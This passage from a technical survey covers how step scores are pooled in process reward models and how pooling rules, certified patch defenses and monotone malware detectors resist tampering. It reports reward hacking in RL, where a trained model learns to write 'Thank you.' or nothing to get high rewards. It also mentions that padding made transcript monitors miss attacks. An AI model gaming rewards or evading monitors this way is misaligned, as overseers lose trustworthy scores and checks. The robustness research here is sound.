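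For four of the public reward models that Zhang and colleagues examined, the lowest score fell on the last step in more than 40% of solutions. The last step usually contains the final answer, so in those cases the minimum reflects the score of the answer, even though it appears to identify the weakest step.

### Small differences between the rules

The pooling rule often matters little when the only goal is to choose among solutions to the same problem. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compared using the last step's score with using the product of the step scores on solutions from four language models, and the average accuracies differed by at most one percentage point. *Grounding the Score* (2026) tested five rules on problems with images and found the geometric mean best or nearly best. For code, *FunPRM* (2026) describes the plain average as typical.

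*The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) gives a more detailed comparison. Its reward model, BiPRM, reads each solution forward and backward. The table shows average accuracy on two math benchmarks, with 8 to 128 candidate solutions per problem, all from the same generator.

| Model underlying BiPRM | Product | Minimum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rho-Math-1B | 35.5% | 35.6% | 36.2% | 36.7% |
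| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.1% | 48.4% | 48.5% | 45.6% |
| Deepseek-Math-7B | 46.4% | 47.0% | 47.2% | 44.8% |

The mean did slightly better than the minimum, but the paper adopts the minimum because a single error invalidates a proof. The maximum is the highest *correctness* score, so a proof with one good step can score well however many bad steps it has. It did worst with the two stronger models, as expected, but best with the weakest, which is hard to explain unless that model's low scores were mostly noise.

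Better local scores made a bigger difference. In one example, a solution has a wrongly guessed formula in its second step, followed by a false proof based on it. A forward-only model scored the five steps 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.99, so no pooling rule could have revealed the error. BiPRM scored them 1.00, 0.31, 0.38, 0.01 and 0.17.

Pooling scores across solutions also improves results. *SCAN* (2025) adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total, which did better than picking the single solution with the highest minimum score.

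### Learning which step to blame

Final answers are much easier to label than steps. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) train a reward model using only final-answer labels by treating the task as multiple-instance learning. Each piece is a *prefix* (the problem plus all steps up to some point) and counts as positive if it contains an error. The standard multiple-instance assumption then holds, since one faulty prefix makes the whole solution faulty.

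Training such a model on the maximum of its predicted error scores failed because the last prefix contains the entire solution, so the model can predict the label from that prefix alone. In wrong solutions, the trained model's scores stayed near zero until the last step and then rose sharply. Its ability to find errors improved at first and then collapsed.

Jia and colleagues replaced the maximum with the softmax-weighted mean, which gives every prefix some weight. They also changed how training uses the weights. If $p_i$ is the error score of prefix $i$, $w_i$ its weight and $S$ the pooled score, then

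$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial p_i} = \frac{w_i}{\tau}\,(\tau+p_i-S) .$$

In a wrong solution, training raises $S$. Prefixes with high error scores get an extra push upward, while those with scores far enough below $S$ get pushed down. An early mistake about which step is wrong can therefore reinforce itself. Jia and colleagues treat the weights as constants when computing the derivative, so it reduces to $w_i$. This change raised the average F1 score on ProcessBench from 62.5 to 64.3 in a test that used human-checked data.

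With ordinary final-answer labels, the method had an average F1 score of 40.2 when built on a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 38.1 for the next best method that doesn't need human step labels. On a 3-billion-parameter model, the scores were 37.6 and 30.9. On the larger model, the lead came from the two easier parts of ProcessBench, and the runner-up did better on both sets of olympiad-level problems. Zhang and colleagues reached a much higher score, 56.5, with human step labels.

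These main tests used a temperature of 1. Error scores lie between 0 and 1, so the prefix with the highest score can have at most 2.7 times the weight of the prefix with the lowest. This makes the rule closer to a plain mean than to the "weakest link" of the title. On the human-checked data, a temperature of 0.2 worked best, which raises the maximum ratio to 148.

Final-answer labels are also sometimes wrong about the steps, because faulty reasoning can lead to a correct answer. To test the effect of such errors, Jia and colleagues replaced 20% of the correct solutions in the human-checked training data with faulty ones still labeled "correct". The F1 score fell only from 64.3 to 62.0.

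### Training a model to raise its pooled score

A pooled score becomes less reliable when it is used to select the highest-scoring candidates. In *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, the forward-only version of the smallest model chose a correct solution for 43.6% of problems in one benchmark when choosing from eight candidates, but for only 29.5% when choosing from 128. The larger set was more likely to include a wrong solution that happened to score well. The bidirectional version, BiPRM, fell only from 47.5% to 44.6%.

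Reinforcement learning selects much more strongly, because it changes the model that writes the solutions. The usual method credits each step with its own reward plus all later rewards. If every step earns a reward of 0.5, a solution with ten steps earns 5 and one with 20 earns 10, so a model can increase its total by adding harmless steps. Averaging removes this incentive, but extra good steps still dilute a bad one. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), which covers AI agents for data analysis, names the sum and the mean as the typical rules for combining step rewards.

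Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, proposed the minimum as a remedy. If step $w$ has the lowest reward, every step up to and including $w$ gets that reward as its credit, and later steps get zero. To implement this, they multiply each reward $r_i$ by a weight that is larger for lower rewards:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/\tau}}\; r_i .$$

The usual training program then sums the $r_i^{*}$, which gives a softmax-weighted mean that leans toward the lowest reward. At very low temperatures, this mean equals the minimum.

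One of their training examples shows the difference. A wrong solution has three planning steps followed by six calculation steps. The step rewards are 0.97, 0.75, 0.99, 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22 and −0.32. They add up to 2.54, so the sum gives the first step a large positive credit even though the solution fails. All three planning steps get positive credit, and all six calculation steps get negative credit. Training on such examples teaches the model to plan without ever solving the problem, as Cheng and colleagues observed. With the weighted rewards, every step gets negative credit, and the fifth step, where the first error occurs, gets the most.

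The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 math problems. With summed rewards, training collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, the model averaged about 30% on five math benchmarks, compared with 39.5% before training. With minimum-based credit, training remained stable for more than 200 updates. Cheng and colleagues report a final average of 49.3%, but their five published scores average 48.3%, the same as for a model trained only on whether its final answers were correct. However, the minimum-based version needed only about 30% as many updates as that model to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark.

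It eventually failed too. At update 270, the rewards kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had learned to write replies such as "Thank you." or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues explain that the reward model processes text from left to right, so it gives a harmless opening a high score even if no solution follows. Unlike a sum, which rewards long solutions, the minimum favors short ones because every further step is another chance for a low score, and this may add to the problem.

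Adding a reward for correct final answers on a tenth of the problems prevented this failure and raised the average to 53.3%. Nearly all of that gain came from one benchmark of 40 problems, where the score rose from 60% to 82.5%, a difference of nine problems. On the other four benchmarks, the average rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Even with this reward, a run on another model failed when the step rewards were doubled. The model began to produce long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer, and training collapsed within five updates.

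## When someone tampers with the input

Training a model to raise a pooled score can produce text that scores well without being correct. People who want a particular verdict can also create such inputs on purpose. A spammer may add ordinary words to a message so that a filter lets it through, and a prankster may put a sticker on a stop sign so that a car misreads it. Some pooling rules have a provable limit on how far an attacker can move the verdict, whatever the attacker writes or draws.

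### How far each rule can move

Suppose an input has $n$ pieces with scores between 0 and 1, and each score depends only on its own piece. An attacker can alter $k$ of the pieces or add new ones.

When the verdict is based on the maximum local score, altering one piece is enough to cause a false alarm. Hiding real evidence is harder, because the attacker has to alter every piece that scores above the threshold. Adding pieces never helps to hide it, since extra scores can't lower the maximum.

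If scores range from 0 to 1, altering $k$ of $n$ pieces moves the mean by at most $k/n$. If 1,000 pieces have a mean of 0.53 and the threshold is 0.5, altering 20 of them can't reverse the verdict, because the mean moves by at most 0.02. But adding $a$ pieces that score 0 multiplies the mean by $n/(n+a)$, so adding 61 such pieces is enough to bring it below 0.5.

The bound of $k/n$ fails for logits, which have no upper limit. One piece with a logit of 10,000 raises the mean of 1,000 pieces by about 10. *Clipping* replaces every score below a limit $L$ with $L$ and every score above a limit $U$ with $U$, so the mean can move by at most $k(U-L)/n$. The drawback is that clipping also lowers scores above $U$ that come from real evidence.

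The median and the trimmed mean depend on the order of the scores. If someone alters $k$ pieces, the new score at any position in the sorted list lies between the original scores $k$ places to either side. So if $n$ is odd and $r=(n+1)/2$ is the middle position, the new median lies between $s_{(r+k)}$ and $s_{(r-k)}$, as long as $k$ is less than $r$. Adding $a$ low-scoring pieces moves the median by about $a/2$ places.

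The trimmed mean drops the $b$ highest and $b$ lowest scores and averages the rest. If $k$ is at most $b$, it moves by at most

$$\frac{k}{n-2b}\,\big(s_{(1)}-s_{(n)}\big) ,$$

where $s_{(1)}$ and $s_{(n)}$ are the highest and lowest scores before the tampering. If those are 1 and 0, this limit is looser than the mean's $k/n$. Trimming helps when the original scores are close together.

The table shows two invented documents of 100 pieces. The harmless one has scores spread evenly from 0.05 to 0.15, and the attacker raises ten of them to 1. The harmful one has 20 pieces at 0.95 and 80 at 0.05, and the attacker adds 900 more pieces at 0.05. The trimmed mean drops the highest 10% and the lowest 10% of scores.

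| Rule | Harmless | Harmless, ten pieces altered | Harmful | Harmful, 900 pieces added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Mean | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Mean of scores clipped at 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Median | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 11th highest score | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Clipping and the median resist the altered pieces, but they rank the harmful document below the harmless one even without tampering. The 11th highest score handles both attacks. It flags a document when at least 11 pieces score above the threshold, so ten altered pieces can't cause a false alarm and added pieces can't remove an alarm. But it misses every document with ten or fewer harmful pieces, so it can't be used to find a single leaked password.

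Adding pieces to the input can't lower a score computed with noisy-OR or a top-$k$ average with a fixed $k$. It can lower a score computed with the softmax-weighted mean, attention pooling or the top 1%, because the added pieces dilute the harmful ones. An attacker can also lower the maximum of rolling means by inserting harmless pieces in the middle of a harmful passage.

### Scores that depend on their surroundings

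All these limits are on the number of altered *scores*. If the detector uses a piece's surroundings to score it, one small change to the input can alter many scores.

Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, measured this in ResNet-50, a common image classifier. Each of its local features depends on a region of 483 by 483 pixels, which is larger than the 224-by-224 images such networks usually process. They added patches covering 3% of the pixels to pictures from ImageNette, a dataset with ten easy classes. The share of wrong local predictions rose from 15% to 56%, and the classifier got 99% of the pictures wrong. The patches also produced extremely high local scores for the wrong class, which dominated the average.

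Language models have a similar problem. Their activations at each token depend on all the text before it, so text added at the beginning of a document can change every later score. Text added at the end leaves the earlier scores unchanged, so their maximum can't fall. Scoring each chunk separately restores the guarantee that added text can't lower the maximum, but loses the context that some violations depend on. A language model that reads a whole transcript at once has no such guarantee, and harmless padding alone made the monitors described earlier miss attacks.

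### A vote that no patch can overturn

A defense can make each local score independent of its surroundings by hiding them. In *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, Levine and Feizi (2020) give a classifier one vertical band of the picture at a time and blank out the rest. On each band, the classifier can vote for one class, several or none, and the class with the most votes wins.

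Suppose the bands are $s$ pixels wide and one starts at every pixel column, wrapping around at the right edge. A patch $m$ pixels wide overlaps a band only if the band starts somewhere from $s-1$ columns before the patch's left edge to the patch's last column. That makes

$$m+s-1$$

bands. At worst, the patch takes each of these votes from the winner and gives it to the runner-up, which changes the difference between them by 2. If $N_c$ is the number of votes for the winning class $c$, no patch of this size can change the result when

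$$N_c-\max_{c'\ne c} N_{c'} > 2(m+s-1) .$$

If a patch is 42 pixels wide, each band is 25 pixels wide and the picture has 224 bands, the patch touches 66 bands and the winner's margin over the runner-up must exceed 132 votes. If all the losing votes go to one class, the winner needs at least 179 of the 224. If they're scattered and the runner-up has only five, 138 are enough. Narrower bands would lower the required margin, but the classifier would make more mistakes because each band would show even less of the picture than the current 11%.

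This result is a *certificate*, a proof that no attack of the assumed kind can change the verdict on one particular input. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test inputs that the system classifies correctly and with a certificate. On ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes, Levine and Feizi's method had an ordinary accuracy of 44.6% and a certified accuracy of 13.9%. They stress that a certified verdict can still be incorrect, because the wrong class can win the vote by a wide margin.

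The proof also holds only for the assumed patch. Two patches of 42 pixels could touch 132 bands, so the margin would have to exceed 264, which is more than the total number of votes. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) raises this objection for medical images, where artifacts may be irregular or spread over several regions.

### Masks instead of bands

PatchCleanser, a defense from 2022, gives the classifier much more of the picture. It covers one region at a time with a blank mask, using enough overlapping masks that at least one of them completely hides any patch of the assumed size. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) explains its certificate, which guarantees that no single patch can change the final answer if the classifier gives the right answer on the clean picture under every *pair* of masks.

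To see why, suppose someone has added a patch. One of the masks hides it completely, so the masked picture is the same as the clean one under that mask. The classifier therefore gives the right answer, and keeps giving it whichever second mask is added. A different first mask may leave the patch visible and lead to a wrong answer, but that answer can't stay the same under every second mask, because one of them hides the patch and brings back the right answer. When the single-mask answers disagree, PatchCleanser returns a minority answer that stays the same under every second mask, or the majority answer if there is none.

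The table shows results on ImageNet. The 32-pixel patches cover about 2% of the picture. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) and *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) each compared several defenses.

| Defense | Tested by | Patch width | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes over bands (2020) | Levine and Feizi | 42 pixels | 44.6% | 13.9% |
| Votes over bands (2020) | Lyu and colleagues | 32 pixels | 44.4% | 14.0% |
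| Improved votes (2024) | Zhou and colleagues | 32 pixels | 71.4% | 41.2% |
| Pairs of masks, PatchCURE (2024) | Zhou and colleagues | 32 pixels | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| Pairs of masks, PatchCleanser (2022) | Lyu and colleagues | 32 pixels | 83.9% | 62.1% |

Without a defense, the classifier in the last row had an accuracy of 84.8%, so masking lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point. Zhou and colleagues tested two defenses on the same underlying network, so the ten-point gap in ordinary accuracy between voting and masking is good evidence for masking. Still, PatchCleanser provides no proof for about a quarter of the photos it classifies correctly.

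Lyu and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 75.5% for their own method, which uses only one round of masks. This figure is not comparable with those in the table, because they prove that at least six masks hide any patch but not that the final vote is safe. If exactly six masked copies give the same answer, the method returns it, and otherwise it usually returns the majority answer. If a patch left the right answer in a seventh copy and produced the same wrong answer in all the others, the wrong answer would win the majority.

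Masking fails when all the evidence fits under one mask. Saxena and colleagues applied PatchCleanser to German traffic signs, with 36 masks and patches covering 2.4% of the pixels. A certificate requires 666 correct predictions per picture, one for each single mask and each pair of masks. ResNet-50 recognized 99.2% of the signs without a defense, but only 4.8% had a certificate. A smaller network had a certificate for 1.7% of the signs and for none of the 651 speed-limit signs, because a mask over the center hides the digits and makes 30, 50 and 80 look alike.

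Training ResNet-50 on pictures covered by the same pairs of masks raised its certified accuracy to 60.0%. Ordinary accuracy with the defense fell from 96.1% to 93.7%, while accuracy under simulated patch attacks rose from 74.6% to 85.7%. Those attacks targeted the undefended network, so attacks designed for the defense might lower accuracy further. However, no patch of the assumed size can reduce accuracy on these test images below 60.0%.

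Benchmarks also calculate certificates on clean pictures with known labels, whereas a deployed system may receive a picture that already has a patch. Zhou and colleagues prove that the usual check with pairs of masks can never certify a picture whose patch has fooled the undefended classifier. The mask that hides the patch restores the original answer, so the answers disagree and the check fails.

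Their own method, MRCert, tries combinations of up to four masks. Among photos where a 16-pixel patch had fooled the undefended classifier, it returned the right label with a certificate for 35.1%. With 32-pixel patches, it did so for 24.8%. The extra checks are stricter, so on clean photos its certified accuracy for 32-pixel patches was 39.5%, below PatchCURE's 53.4%.

### Detectors whose score cannot fall

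An attacker hiding malware often can't remove the harmful parts without breaking the program, but adding harmless-looking code or data is much easier. Voting over parts of a file gives only limited protection, because the attacker can keep adding parts. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024), certified accuracy fell to zero once the added content was as large as the original file.

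A *monotone* detector has no such limit, because its score never falls when someone adds content. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, achieve this by banning negative weights. If $x_i$ is 1 when a file contains feature $i$ and 0 otherwise, their simplest detector flags the file when

$$\sum_i w_i x_i \ge |b|, \qquad w_i \ge 0 .$$

Adding a feature either raises the sum or leaves it unchanged, so harmless features can't lower it. Harmless examples still influence training, where they help set the threshold $|b|$.

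The table shows how this affected accuracy when there was no attack. MalConv is a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes, and the second detector checks for specific six-byte sequences.

| Detector | Accuracy without the restriction | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Malware, MalConv | 94.1% | 89.4% |
| Malware, byte sequences | 95.5% | 91.1% |
| Spam, 2006 messages | 96.5% | 82.6% |
| Spam, 2007 messages | 99.7% | 93.6% |

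For malware, nearly all of the loss came from missed malicious files. MalConv's sensitivity fell from 97.2% to 88.8%, while its precision barely changed. Evidently, some malicious files contain little that is suspicious by itself, and the unrestricted detector caught them partly because they lacked the usual signs of a harmless program.

Kouzemtchenko (2018) explains in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* that a network without negative weights can learn only monotone rules on yes-or-no features. These rules combine features with "and" and "or" but never "not". Such a network can learn "sends text messages and hides its icon" but not "sends text messages and is not a messaging app". This restriction is hard to avoid because, according to *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025), any robust detector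 can be rewritten as a monotone one with suitably changed features.

The guarantee holds only if every step from the file to the score is monotone. In Fleshman and colleagues' tests, added content still got 0.6% of malicious files past the restricted MalConv, compared with 95.4% for the original. MalConv fills short files up to a fixed length with a padding symbol, which the trained model treated as weak evidence of malware. Added content replaced some of the padding and so removed some of that evidence. *Mal2GCN* (2021) cites later studies in which the restricted MalConv remained vulnerable. The Mal2GCN detector has two networks, and restricting only one of them wasn't enough.

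Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, use the maximum to reduce the loss of accuracy. Their detector, MalSets, reads a list of text strings from an Android app, such as the permissions it requests. A network $\phi$ turns each string separately into a vector, and the detector takes the maximum of each coordinate over the whole list $S$:

$$f(S) = b+\sum_j w_j \max_{s\in S}\phi_j(s), \qquad w_j \ge 0 .$$

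An added string can only raise these maxima, so only the weights $w_j$ need the restriction, and $\phi$ can be any network. Without the restriction, a higher maximum can lower the score, much as attention pooling can learn to rely on the absence of something harmless. In simulated attacks where the attacker knew the whole model, added code hid about 96% of the malware that the unrestricted version had detected, but hid none from MalSets.

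MalSets still scores lower than its unrestricted version, with an F1 score of 38.4 out of 100 compared with 48.1 on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. Earlier monotone detectors scored at most 23.9, and DeepDrebin, a standard unrestricted network, scored 37.5, slightly below MalSets. When simulated attackers modified all the malware and the detectors were retrained on it every month, the unrestricted version fell to between 30.3 and 36.7, while MalSets stayed at 38.4. Whether the restriction is worthwhile therefore depends on how many attackers add harmless content.

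Part of the improvement over earlier monotone detectors comes from using every string instead of a fixed list of 10,000. If a harmless app contains all the features of a malicious one, a monotone detector must score the harmless app at least as high. Herzog and colleagues found such a harmless app for 32% of the malware when they used the fixed list, but for only 3% when they used all strings. Their guarantee doesn't cover attackers who rewrite the malicious code itself or tamper with the training data.

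Setting a separate threshold for each range of lengths can also undo the guarantee. In the earlier calculation for the maximum, keeping false alarms at 1% required a threshold of 3.09 for ten pieces and 4.26 for 1,000. The detector therefore flags a ten-piece document if one piece scores 4. If someone adds 990 harmless pieces, the maximum is still at least 4, but the threshold rises to 4.26, so the document may pass. To keep the guarantee, the threshold must not rise with length, so long harmless documents will cause more false alarms. A second detector can check those alarms, but adding text must not be able to change its verdict from flagged to harmless either.
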